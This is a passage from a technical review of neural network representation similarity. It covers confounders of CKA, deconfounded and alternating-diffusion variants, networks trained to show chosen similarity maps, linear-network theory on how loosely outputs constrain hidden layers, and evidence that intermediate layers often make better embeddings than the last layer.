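Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks of different designs and widths. When they made a network deeper, the map suggested that the new layers sat between the old ones. Wider networks were more similar to one another, and early layers reached high similarity at smaller widths than later layers did. The width confounder can also produce this increase in similarity, so the increase is weaker evidence than the layer matching.

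### Similarity that the architecture or the inputs supply

In a residual network, each block of layers computes a change and adds it to its own input, so that activations pass forward largely intact. This produces high scores whether or not the layers have learned anything similar. Let *X* be what enters a block and *F* the change, and suppose that *F* is uncorrelated with *X*, with the same covariance pattern and a tenth of the variance. The block's output is *X* + *F*, and:

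- CKA between input and output is 1 / 1.1 = 0.91.
- CKA between the change and the output is 0.1 / 1.1 = 0.09.

A similarity map of a residual network's layers looks like a checkerboard if it includes both the activations after each addition and those inside the blocks. Kornblith and colleagues found this pattern in a 62-layer residual network. When they mapped the two kinds of activation separately, layers that process the image at the same resolution resembled one another most in both maps. Mixing the two kinds in one map, or comparing one network's block outputs with another's block interiors, can hide this resemblance.

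Similarities between the inputs can also produce high scores. Two photographs with similar pixels usually have similar activations after one or two layers, even if the weights are random. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding strong noise to all the weights of an image-recognition network. On 20 photographs, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored lower, at 0.95, although both were trained and should share their basic features.

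Their correction removes the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs can explain:

1. Compute the Gram matrix *K*₀ of the raw inputs, for example from pixel values.
2. For each layer's Gram matrix *K*, find the multiple of *K*₀ that fits it best, α = ⟨*K*₀, *K*⟩ / ⟨*K*₀, *K*₀⟩, and subtract it to get *K* − α*K*₀.
3. This difference can have negative eigenvalues, which no set of activation vectors could produce. Set them to zero.
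4. Compute CKA between the two corrected matrices.

Suppose the Gram matrices of two layers each equal *K*₀ plus a part with half the norm of *K*₀, and these two parts are orthogonal to each other and to *K*₀. The cosine between the Gram matrices is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, and this similarity comes entirely from the inputs. After step 2, the cosine is 0.

In the example with 20 photographs, the corrected CKA was 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. Both values are unreliable because the sample is so small, but Cui and colleagues also ran a larger test. They compared a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. At each of eight blocks, they counted how many of the 50 pairs scored higher than pairs of random networks. When the random networks came from adding noise, ordinary CKA distinguished 94 per cent of the trained pairs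 at the second block and none from the third onwards. Corrected CKA distinguished all pairs up to the fourth block and none beyond it. When the random networks came from shuffling the weights, ordinary CKA distinguished all pairs up to the third block and 28 per cent at the fourth, so the correction helped less.

The correction also helped when a language model was fine-tuned on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian text. Fine-tuning should change the model more when the language differs more from English. The rank correlation between CKA and the similarity of the languages rose from −0.36 to 0.92 with the correction, though the test covered only four languages. The correction barely changed how well CKA tracked the accuracy of image classifiers on corrupted photographs (0.139 before, 0.145 after).

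Corrected CKA assumes that the inputs' similarity adds to the layer's own in a fixed proportion, which is less plausible in deep layers. If two trained networks both preserve the geometry of the inputs, the corrected score also leaves out this real similarity. Corrected CKA is better for testing whether two networks have learned similar things, and ordinary CKA is better for testing whether their activations have a similar geometry.

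Davari and colleagues examined whether high similarity between early layers means that networks have learned similar features. They compared three networks of the same design: one trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorise random labels for the same images, and one with random weights. In the first layers, the normally trained network had fairly high CKA with both others, whether or not the networks started from the same weights. But the networks' filters, the small patterns of weights that convolutional layers apply to each patch of an image, looked completely different. Linear probes trained on the early layers also differed in accuracy.

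The probes are better evidence here than the filters. CKA ignores rotations of the activations, so layers with different-looking filters can have the same geometry and a high score. A difference in what a probe can read means the layers are not equally useful for the task, and CKA did not reflect this.

Kornblith and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the early layers of their networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, resembled each other much more than they resembled those of untrained networks. How closely trained early layers resemble untrained ones therefore seems to depend on the network's design. Researchers studying early layers can measure this directly by including an untrained network of the same design.

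### Blocks of similar layers in large networks

When Nguyen and colleagues made residual networks wider or deeper, a large bright square, which they called the block structure, appeared in their maps of layer similarity, mostly in the last two of the networks' three stages. It also appeared in networks without residual connections, so those connections cannot be the whole cause. The block structure depended on the size of the network relative to its training data. Narrower networks also developed it when trained on fewer images.

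The block of similar layers came from a single direction. The first principal component explained a large share of the variance in each of the block's layers, and it was nearly the same from layer to layer. As that share approaches 1, CKA approaches ⟨*u*₁, *v*₁⟩², the squared overlap between the two layers' first components. Removing the first component from every layer made the block almost disappear. Layers outside the block were often similar across networks of different sizes, but the block in one network did not match the block in another, even when the two networks differed only in their random starting weights.

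This was puzzling, because a component that dominates so many layers ought to reflect something important in the data, yet each training run produced a different one. The same researchers found the explanation in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022). A small group of images, which they called dominant datapoints, had projections onto the first component that were orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one network these images all had blue backgrounds, and in another, which differed only in its random seed, they had white ones. The dominant datapoints were the same throughout each block, and their activation vectors were much longer than those of other images.

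As the translation theorem in the section on outliers shows, layers that push the same group of images far from the rest have a CKA close to 1. When two networks push away different groups, each containing 1 per cent of the images, CKA instead approaches the squared correlation between the two groupings, about 0.0001, as the distance grows. A few images can therefore produce near-perfect similarity between layers of the same network and almost none between layers of different networks.

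Nguyen and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways. They recomputed CKA without the most dominant 10 per cent of images, and the block vanished in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1 per cent was enough. They also made single-colour images by copying a photograph's top-left pixel over the whole picture. Plain blue images produced even larger activations in the "blue" network than the photographs they came from, while plain white ones produced much smaller activations. The "white" network showed the opposite pattern.

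These tests show that the block is a real property of the activations and not just an artefact of the formula. But the block doesn't mean that the layers treat all images alike, since the score depends very little on the other 90 or 99 per cent of images. Some layers in a block seem to contribute little, since removing several of them in the 2020 study caused little loss of accuracy. RBF and cosine kernels were also sensitive to the dominant images, though the linear kernel produced the strongest blocks.

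The block takes shape early in training, but the dominant images continue to change until the end. Randomly altering the colours of training images weakened the block, and a penalty on the first principal component removed it without harming accuracy on new images. A large network can therefore be accurate without a block. The almost uniform map that Yang and colleagues found for two Qwen3 language models has a related cause, except that a few units with very large activations dominate instead of a few images.

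### Training a network to produce a chosen map

Davari and colleagues tested how far a layer similarity map can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. They took a convolutional network that classified 85.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and trained it further to reproduce its original outputs while making its map match a target they had chosen. The weight on matching the target shrank whenever accuracy fell by more than a set amount and grew otherwise.

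With linear CKA, accuracy was 85.4 per cent when the target was high similarity between the first and last layers, 85.5 per cent for high similarity among all layers, and 85.4 per cent for low similarity among all layers. The researchers also used pictures as targets, including a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword. The resulting maps clearly resembled the pictures, and accuracy stayed between 85.3 and 85.7 per cent. On corrupted versions of the photographs, accuracy averaged 66.0 per cent for the original network and 65.5 to 66.0 per cent for the three networks with altered similarity.

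They also trained wide residual networks to reproduce the similarity map of a narrow one, which removed their block structure. This changed the accuracy of the three networks, initially 93.7 to 93.9 per cent, by at most 0.6 points. Making layers dissimilar sometimes reduced accuracy more. In a vision transformer, making all the blocks dissimilar reduced accuracy from 88.7 to 85.2 per cent, while making them all alike reduced it by only 0.2 points. With RBF CKA and a bandwidth of 0.4 times the median distance, the convolutional network's accuracy fell to 81.7 per cent when its layers had to be dissimilar.

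The experiment shows that networks with nearly the same accuracy can have very different maps, so a difference between two maps is not by itself evidence that the networks perform differently. It also shows that a network can perform well when its early and late layers are similar, contrary to what earlier maps had suggested.

This result does not prove that ordinary training produces misleading maps. These networks were explicitly trained to change their CKA scores, and the one the researchers examined did so by moving part of one class far away. Ordinary training does not have this goal, although the dominant images in large networks show that it can produce a similar shift. The maps were also accurate in a narrow sense, because the activations had changed. The result matters most for models whose training is unknown, since a developer could deliberately shape a map with little loss in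 the model's accuracy.

### Reducing a map to one number

Studies that compare many networks usually need one score per pair, so they have to summarise each map. Suppose two networks with three layers each have this map:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **A2** | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **A3** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The highest score is 0.90, and the mean of all nine is 0.43. The mean over layers at the same depth is 0.67, and the score for the last layers is 0.30. Depending on which number is used, the same map can support the conclusion that the networks are nearly identical or that they have little in common.

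Researchers can use the maximum similarity across pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues did, without knowing which layers correspond. Apart from the inflation described in the previous section, its main weakness is that a single pair of similar layers is enough to produce a high score. Two networks can score close to 1 even if they are similar only in their first layers, where the inputs still determine most of the geometry.

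The problem with the mean over all pairs of layers, used in the 2026 study of interacting language models, is that it depends on how varied each network's layers are as well as on how similar the networks are. A network compared with itself scores below 1 unless all its layers are alike. This score might be 0.4 for a network whose layers differ a lot from one another and 0.8 for a network with a large block of similar layers.

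Comparing layers at a matched depth avoids both problems if the depths correspond, as they should for two networks with the same architecture. *ReSi* (2025), a benchmark for similarity measures, compares the final hidden layer by default. This choice is simple and reproducible but ignores the earlier layers.

### Comparing whole networks

Some recent methods compare all the layers at once. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, mention one from the same year that matches the layers of two networks through optimal transport, a technique for finding the cheapest overall assignment between two sets. Their own method combines the layers of each network into one table before comparing. It borrows from diffusion geometry, which describes a dataset through a random walk that moves more often between similar points:

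1. For each chosen layer, centre the Gram matrix of the *N* inputs.
2. Scale it so that no entry is below −1/*N*, and add 1/*N* to every entry. Each row now contains no negative numbers and sums to 1, so it can serve as a list of probabilities for moving from one input to another.
3. Multiply the tables of all chosen layers of one network together. This is called alternating diffusion, because the walk takes one step in each layer.
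4. Do the same for the other network and compute CKA between the two products. The result is called AD-CKA.

In the square from earlier sections, the walk from corner A stays there with probability ½, moves to B or C with probability ¼ each, and never moves to the opposite corner D. Two inputs get a high value in the product of two layers only if the walk can go from one to the other through inputs that are close in each layer. The product tends to weaken similarity that occurs in only one layer.

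The random walk's algebra simplifies because the rows of a centred Gram matrix sum to zero. The added 1/*N* therefore drops out when the product is centred, leaving the product of the layers' centred Gram matrices, up to scale. Multiplying one layer's centred Gram matrix by itself, as in a variant called multi-scale CKA, squares every eigenvalue. This strengthens CKA's emphasis on high-variance directions, lowering the score between the square and its copy stretched by 3 from 0.78 to 0.72.

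Khandait and Gerken tested the method on *ReSi*, where ten networks that differ only in their random seeds form 45 pairs. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure's scores and the actual differences between the networks, where higher is better.

| Networks | Difference in | CKA | AD-CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Accuracy | −0.06 | 0.43 |
| SmolLM2 | Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| BERT | Outputs | 0.48 | 0.40 |
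| SmolLM2 | Outputs | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 | Accuracy | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| ResNet101 | Accuracy | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| VGG11 | Accuracy | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| VGG19 | Accuracy | −0.20 | 0.10 |

AD-CKA did better in five of the eight comparisons, but not on the residual vision networks. The only large gain was for BERT's accuracy. Gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily be noise, because the 45 pairs come from only ten networks. AD-CKA also did better than CKA on the hardest test by Ding and colleagues, which uses BERT models that differ in both pretraining and fine-tuning and measures their accuracy on unusual sentences. There the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for sentences with antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for those with numbers.

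For the language models, layers spread across the whole depth worked best for predicting differences in accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best for predicting differences in outputs. A researcher without a known answer to check against would therefore not know which layers to choose. The number of layers is also limited, because the product of many such tables approaches a table whose rows are all the same.

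### How embedding models and language models change with depth

Depth also means different things in different kinds of model. Jiang and colleagues ran the same inputs through 31 models on 30 text tasks, such as classification and retrieval, and measured three things. The first was how far the subspace of the main directions moves from layer to layer, based on the angles between neighbouring layers' subspaces. They gave every subspace the number of directions needed to capture 95 per cent of the last layer's variance. The second was how much each input's nearest neighbours overlap between adjacent layers. The third was how closely each layer's grouping of the inputs matches the last layer's.

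Unlike CKA, the subspace measure depends on which units carry a direction. It is therefore suitable for comparing layers within one transformer, where residual connections let all layers write to the same units, but not for comparing two separately trained models. The table gives the relative depth at which the path of subspaces bends most sharply, and how much neighbour overlap rises from the first third of the layers to the last third.

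| Models | Number | Depth of sharpest bend | Rise in neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding models built on BERT-type encoders | 13 | 0.56 | 0.015 |
| Embedding models built on text-generating models | 12 | 0.89 | 0.144 |
| Text-generating models without embedding training | 6 | 0.78 | 0.121 |

Representations in encoder-based models change direction most around the middle layers, while those in models built on text-generating models do so near the end. In the latter, neighbourhoods also become more stable towards the last layers. Comparing the two types at matched depth could therefore pair a layer after the largest change in direction with one before it. These patterns are averages over each family, so individual models may differ.

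The three measures also suited different purposes. The distance between the first and last subspaces best predicted which of 25 embedding models would do well on the tasks, and it needed no labelled data. The match with the last layer's grouping worked best for choosing which layers to remove from a model. When Jiang and colleagues removed 15 or 20 per cent of the layers, it was the only criterion that beat random choice. Neighbour overlap helped rank models but did not help choose layers to remove. A model's last layer is not always its most useful one, which matters for studies that have only its output embeddings.

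## What output embeddings show about hidden layers

Theiss and colleagues showed that two networks can compute the same function with very different hidden layers. A network with two layers and no nonlinear function between them is enough to explain why, and is simple enough to work out exactly when similar outputs do imply similar hidden layers.

### Three networks with the same outputs

A two-layer linear network turns an input *x* into a hidden vector *h* = *W*₁*x* and then into the output *W*₂*h*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ by *QW*₁ and *W*₂ by *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every input, because *W*₂*Q*⁻¹*QW*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*. But each hidden vector *h* becomes *Qh*, and the inner products that make up the hidden Gram matrix become *h*ᵢᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Qh*ⱼ instead of *h*ᵢᵀ*h*ⱼ. Rotations and reflections preserve these inner products, but other choices of *Q* generally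 change them.

The inputs are the corners of the square from earlier sections, A = (1, 1), B = (1, −1), C = (−1, 1) and D = (−1, −1). We get the second network in the table from the first by using *Q* = (2, 1; 1, 1), where a semicolon separates the rows. The third uses the inverse, (1, −1; −1, 2), instead.

| | First network | Second network | Third network |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W*₁ | (1, 0; 0, 1) | (2, 1; 1, 1) | (1, −1; −1, 2) |
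| *W*₂ | (1, 1; 1, −1) | (0, 1; 2, −3) | (3, 2; 1, 0) |
| Hidden vector of A | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Hidden vector of B | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (2, −3) |
| Cosine between A and B | 0 | 0.83 | −0.83 |
| Output for A | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Output for B | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

The vectors for C and D are the negatives of those for B and A, respectively. Linear CKA between the first network's hidden layer and that of either other network is 0.72, and between the second and third networks' hidden layers it is 0.04. No test of the outputs on any inputs could tell the three networks apart.

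Conversely, if *W*₁ stays the same and only *W*₂ changes, the hidden layers have a CKA of 1, but the outputs can be any linear function of *h*.

### Which solutions fix the hidden similarities

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every pair of weight matrices that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error. They assume only that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower. They distinguish four classes of solution by what the weights minimise besides the error. In the table, *X* holds the training inputs, so *W*₁*X* holds all the hidden vectors.

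| Class | Also minimises | Hidden Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | Almost free |
| Least-squares solutions | ‖*W*₂*W*₁‖² | Almost free |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | ‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | ‖*W*₁‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |

Braun and colleagues showed how freely the hidden vectors can vary among the general solutions. For a task in which the network has to place items in a small hierarchy, they found weights that solved the task perfectly while the items' hidden vectors formed the shape of an elephant. In the two minimum-norm classes, the hidden vectors are unique except for a rotation or reflection, so every solution in a class has the same Gram matrix.

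For minimum representation-norm solutions, the formulas imply that the hidden Gram matrix is the matrix square root of the Gram matrix of the fitted outputs. If the output Gram matrix has eigenvalues 9 and 4, the hidden Gram matrix has the same eigenvectors with eigenvalues 3 and 2. Anyone who knows that a network has this kind of solution can therefore calculate its hidden similarities from its outputs alone. For minimum weight-norm solutions, they would also need the inputs.

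When the inputs vary equally in all directions, as the corners of the square do, both classes give the same geometry up to an overall scale. In the example, that geometry is the original square, which is also the geometry of the first network. The squared weights sum to 6 in the first network, close to the minimum of 5.66, and to 21 in each of the second and third networks.

Braun and colleagues then asked what might push a network towards a minimum-norm solution, and examined three candidates:

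- **Input noise.** Noise ξ in the input adds *W*₂*W*₁ξ to the output. Only the product of the two matrices matters, and *Q* does not change the product. If each input number has noise of variance σ², the expected squared error rises by 4σ² in all three example networks. Robustness to input noise selects the least-squares solutions, which leave the hidden similarities free.
- **Generalisation error.** The error on new data also depends only on the product, so a network can have the lowest possible error on a second dataset with almost any hidden geometry.
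- **Parameter noise.** Noise Ξ₁ and Ξ₂ in the two weight matrices adds *W*₂Ξ₁*x* + Ξ₂*h* + Ξ₂Ξ₁*x* to the output. The first term grows with the size of *W*₂ and the second with the size of the hidden vectors, and *Q* changes both. With noise of variance σ² in every weight, the expected squared error rises by 12σ² in the first network and by 42σ² in the other two, apart from a small term that is the same for all three. The minimum representation-norm solutions are the only ones that keep this rise as small as possible.

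Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which minimum weight-norm solutions minimise. This gives some reason to expect networks trained with weight decay to have more similar hidden layers than the algebra of *Q* alone would suggest. But the theorems describe weights exactly at the minimum, and trained networks only approach it.

Braun and colleagues used simulations to show how badly the usual comparisons can go wrong without this knowledge. They moved networks at random among solutions of one class, without changing the outputs on the training data, and measured how well linear regression predicted one network's hidden layer from another's. On average, the fit was only slightly better for networks with the same function than for networks with different functions, and it depended mainly on the two networks' solution classes. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably for least-squares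 solutions and stayed constant between minimum-norm ones. But even for the same task, a minimum representation-norm solution did not perfectly match a minimum weight-norm solution.

A nonlinear function between the layers, such as a ReLU, rules out most choices of *Q*, because mixing units changes which values are negative. The remaining choices reorder units or multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Braun and colleagues used this rescaling and three other changes that preserve a ReLU network's outputs: adding units with no outgoing weight, duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights, and altering input weights in directions where the training inputs have no component.

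They applied these changes to two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With almost no noise, the changes didn't affect test error. Under input noise, only the change in unused input directions increased the error. Under parameter noise, rescaled networks and those with extra or duplicated units lost accuracy faster than the originals, as the linear theory predicts. Duplication reduced accuracy less than rescaling or adding extra units did, because the noise in the copies partly averages out. In another test, the researchers altered a trained network until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set.

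### Nearly equal output probabilities

Many classifiers and language models return a probability for every class or every possible next token, and these probabilities might constrain the hidden layers more than a single label would. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* gives exact conditions for the last hidden layer. It covers models that score a label *y* by the inner product of a vector *f*(*x*) for the input and a vector *g*(*y*) for the label, and then convert the scores to probabilities. Both vectors have *M* dimensions.

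If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and label, and the first model is diverse, then *f*(*x*) = *Af*′(*x*) for some invertible matrix *A*, where *f* and *f*′ are the embeddings of the first and second models. A model with *M*-dimensional embeddings is diverse if *M* inputs have linearly independent vectors after a reference input's vector is subtracted from each, and *M* labels have linearly independent vectors after the same is done with a reference label. This requires at least *M* + 1 labels. GPT-2 has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. A ten-class classifier with 512 units in its last hidden layer cannot be diverse, because ten labels give at most nine independent differences.

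Like *Q* in the example, *A* can be any invertible matrix. Models with identical probabilities therefore always get a perfect score on CCA, which ignores invertible linear maps, but not always on CKA.

For probabilities that are only nearly equal, even the linear relation can disappear. The study measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and builds two models as follows:

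1. Give every label a vector of length ρ in its own direction, and place each input's vector nearest in direction to the vector of its correct label.
2. Build the second model by exchanging the directions of some labels, and move the inputs of each label along with it.
3. Increase ρ. Both models then give nearly all the probability to the same label for each input, so the KL divergence approaches zero. The input vectors do not move.

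As ρ grew from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the two models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between their input vectors never exceeded 0.001. The same construction gives two classifiers with training losses arbitrarily close to zero and unrelated last layers. This is possible because labels with very low probability under both models contribute almost nothing to the KL divergence, but they still affect the geometry of the last layer.

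Something similar happened with two trained image classifiers that each had a two-dimensional last hidden layer. Their test losses on CIFAR-10 were 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed the truck images between cars and ships and the other between cars and horses. The mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their predictions were far from equal even though they were equally good. A two-dimensional layer also forces the classes into a ring, where swapping neighbours matters more than it would in a layer of ordinary width.

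The study then defines a stricter distance, which compares the log-probabilities of labels whether they are likely or not. It rescales the log-probabilities, measures how much the difference between the two models varies across inputs and across labels, and keeps the largest value. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the two last layers is at most 2*M*ε, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Three conditions have to hold:

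- For a reference input, a reference label and a set with all labels but one, every matrix of label differences or input differences built from the chosen sets is invertible, in both models.
- In both models, the log-odds of each chosen label against the reference label vary from input to input, and each chosen input changes the log-probabilities of some labels more than others, compared with the reference input.
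- The covariance matrices of the transformed vectors are invertible, both within each model and between the two.

The theorem compares the last layers after multiplying each input vector by the matrix of label differences, which gives the log-odds that the model assigns to the labels. It therefore guarantees similarity up to a linear map, as in the case of identical probabilities.

A bound of 2*M*ε is informative only if ε is below 1/(2*M*), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for 1,000. The two image classifiers had a distance of about 1.55, well above both thresholds. In a test with synthetic data, wider networks learned distributions that were closer by this measure and had more similar last layers, so the relation seems to extend beyond the range where the theorem applies. It does not cover earlier layers, for which comparable results do not yet exist.

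### Two networks that draw the same skull

Constructed examples don't show whether networks that arise from real search or training ever differ so much. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of network that draw the same picture. Each network receives the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows its output for every position. Agreement on the picture is therefore much stronger than agreement on a test set.

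The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people saw 15 images at a time and chose which to breed from. An evolutionary algorithm then changed the weights and wiring of the networks that drew the chosen images. One line of descent led to a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into an ordinary layered one that does the same computation. They then trained the same architecture by gradient descent from random weights until it drew an effectively identical skull.

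Every hidden unit can also be displayed as an image. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network might alter the height of the mouth or close one eye, but the image would still show a skull. Such changes in the trained network distorted the picture incoherently.

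The trained network might contain the same features in a rotated form, spread over many units, and CKA would ignore such a rotation. Kumar and colleagues addressed this possibility by looking at principal components instead of single units and by changing the weights in random directions, and the contrast between the networks remained. However, the evidence is visual and comes from a few small networks, and their suggestion that large language models have the same disorder is a hypothesis. The weight changes do agree with one result of the linear theory, that networks with the same outputs can respond very differently to changes in their weights. This matters to anyone who plans to fine-tune a model after judging it by its outputs.

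### The last layer as a stand-in for the whole model

Experiments can test whether output embeddings represent a network's other layers. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the activations of every layer as embeddings for 32 text tasks, including classification and clustering. They tested models including the text generators Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one, by 2 to 16 per cent on average, and the best layer was often around the middle.

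Searching for the best layer inflates this gain, just as it inflates CKA. A gain of 2 per cent therefore means little, but 16 per cent is too large to dismiss as an effect of the search. Skean and colleagues attribute the gain to the training objective. The last layers of a text-generating model specialise in predicting the next token, which is not what classification or clustering needs.

Results from image models supported this explanation. AIM learns by predicting the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token, and its accuracy peaked at intermediate layers. In four vision transformers trained in other ways (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), accuracy rose steadily up to the final layers.

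*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to more recent models and to speech. Its method uses labelled examples to choose three or four layers that complement one another, joins their activations and trains a linear classifier on the result. The table compares this classifier's accuracy with that of one trained on the last layer alone.

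| Model | Task | Last layer | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (text) | Topic of a request | 78.1% | 94.5% |
| BERT-large (text) | Topic of a request | 95.3% | 97.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (speech) | Detecting faked speech | 90.9% | 98.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (speech) | Recognising emotion | 37.8% | 69.1% |
| DINOv2-S (images) | Model of car | 48.6% | 60.9% |
| MAE-B (images) | Model of car | 7.4% | 15.5% |
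| DeiT-B (images) | Breed of dog | 93.7% | 93.5% |

These gains come from combining layers, so they do not directly confirm that a single middle layer beats the last one. They also do not depend much on how the layers are chosen. With ModernBERT, four random layers reached 93.9 per cent on the first task, almost as much as the selected ones. The last four layers together reached only 79.2 per cent, which suggests that the improvement comes from adding earlier layers and not just from giving the classifier more input features.

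The useful layers varied with the task and the training. For speech, the method chose the first four layers for detecting fakes and layers around the middle for recognising emotion. For MAE and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, it mostly chose the last few layers, in line with the results of Skean and colleagues. For CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, it more often chose middle layers. A last-layer embedding therefore represents some models better than others.

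López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that they also support an advantage for intermediate layers. In 22 of the studies, researchers fitted a linear map from a model's activations to the brain recordings, so the result concerns how well the activations predict the recordings, not how similar their geometries are.

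The last layer's activations are computed from those of earlier layers, so they can lose information about the input but cannot add any. Two models may discard different information and still end with similar embeddings. Comparing the activations of one middle layer from each model would show the difference.

### Pooling, rescaling and cosine similarity

Steps such as pooling have usually changed output embeddings before anyone compares them. If a text's two tokens have the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) in one model and (1, 1) and (1, 1) in another, mean pooling returns (1, 1) for both. Pooled embeddings can therefore match perfectly even when the token vectors are arranged quite differently.

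Another common step is to divide every vector by its length, which makes inner products equal to cosine similarities. In the linear example, this raises CKA between the second and third networks from 0.04 to 0.18, and between the first and second from 0.72 to 0.77. Which values are right depends on whether the lengths carry information that matters to the study.

Cosine similarity itself depends on the choice of *Q*. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, points out that multiplying the last hidden layer of a classifier, linear or nonlinear, by any invertible matrix *D* leaves the outputs unchanged if the output weights are multiplied by *D*⁻¹. The cosine between two transformed vectors equals the cosine between the original vectors under the inner product defined by *D*ᵀ*D*. In the example, such transformations changed the cosine between A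 and B from 0 to 0.83 or −0.83.

Cain applied such transformations to two trained networks without changing any predictions. The cosine between two inputs changed by 0.13 on average in a small network for handwritten digits, and by 0.05 in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In both networks, the Jaccard overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after was about 0.72. Cain interprets this as a change in roughly 28 per cent of the neighbours, but the Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list, so 0.72 means that about 8.4 of the ten neighbours stayed and 16 per cent changed.

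CKA is stable under rotations but not under such transformations in general, as the CKA of 0.04 in the example shows, although Cain groups it with the methods that remain more stable under them. Whitening, which rescales the activations until they vary equally in all directions, removes the ambiguity. Any two versions of a layer that differ by an invertible map become rotations of each other after whitening, so the CKA between them is 1. As with CCA, the drawback is that noisy directions count as much as the others.

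The ambiguity is smaller for models trained to produce text embeddings. Their training usually adjusts the similarities between embeddings directly, and users rely on those similarities, so the geometry of the embeddings is part of what these models are designed to provide. But geometry trained for one purpose may not reflect all of a text's content.

Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on physical quantities, where the correct distances are known. They embedded phrases such as "5 meters" and checked whether similarity fell as the difference in quantity grew. They scored each model with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, scaled so that 0 is random order and 100 is perfect order. The best model scored 50 and the average was 36. In the two models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3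 meters". Newer and larger models were not consistently better.

Opitz and Michail compared embeddings of random numbers written as text to find out what the similarities depended on. In 19 of the 24 models, similarity was more closely related to how much the digits or tokens resembled each other than to how close the numbers were. For EmbeddingGemma, the correlation was 52 with textual resemblance and 3 with numerical distance. A linear probe, which could give more weight to any columns that encoded quantity, raised the average score on unseen pairs only from 33 to 36.

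Two embedding models could thus get a high similarity score on such texts because both respond to the same digits, just as resemblance among the photographs in the previous section produced high scores. The models' hidden layers may still encode the quantities, since the probe was applied only to the final embeddings. Information about quantity that a linear classifier could extract from a middle layer may be lost, or hard to extract, by the last one.

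### When outputs do constrain the hidden layers

Outputs constrain hidden layers more tightly when the task requires more information about the input. Suppose the inputs are the four corners of the square, and two networks have to output only whether the first number is positive. One network can keep both numbers in its hidden layer while the other drops the second, and CKA between the two layers is then 0.71. If the networks have to identify the corner, both hidden layers must keep enough information to distinguish all four.

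Almudévar and Ortega (2026) generalized this idea in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. Usable information is the amount by which a representation lowers the loss of the best predictor from a chosen family, such as all linear classifiers. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither gives that family usable information about the task that the other lacks. They are representationally similar if the same holds when the task is to reconstruct the input.

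If two representations are functionally similar on a detailed task, they are also functionally similar on every coarser task derived from it, provided that the family of predictors allows the extra step. Every deterministic task is a coarser version of reconstructing the input, so representational similarity implies functional similarity on all of them. The converse fails because networks can solve a task equally well while discarding different details that the task does not need. By this argument, agreement between two language models on the probabilities of 50,000 possible next tokens should be stronger evidence that their hidden layers are similar than agreement between two ten-class classifiers on their labels.

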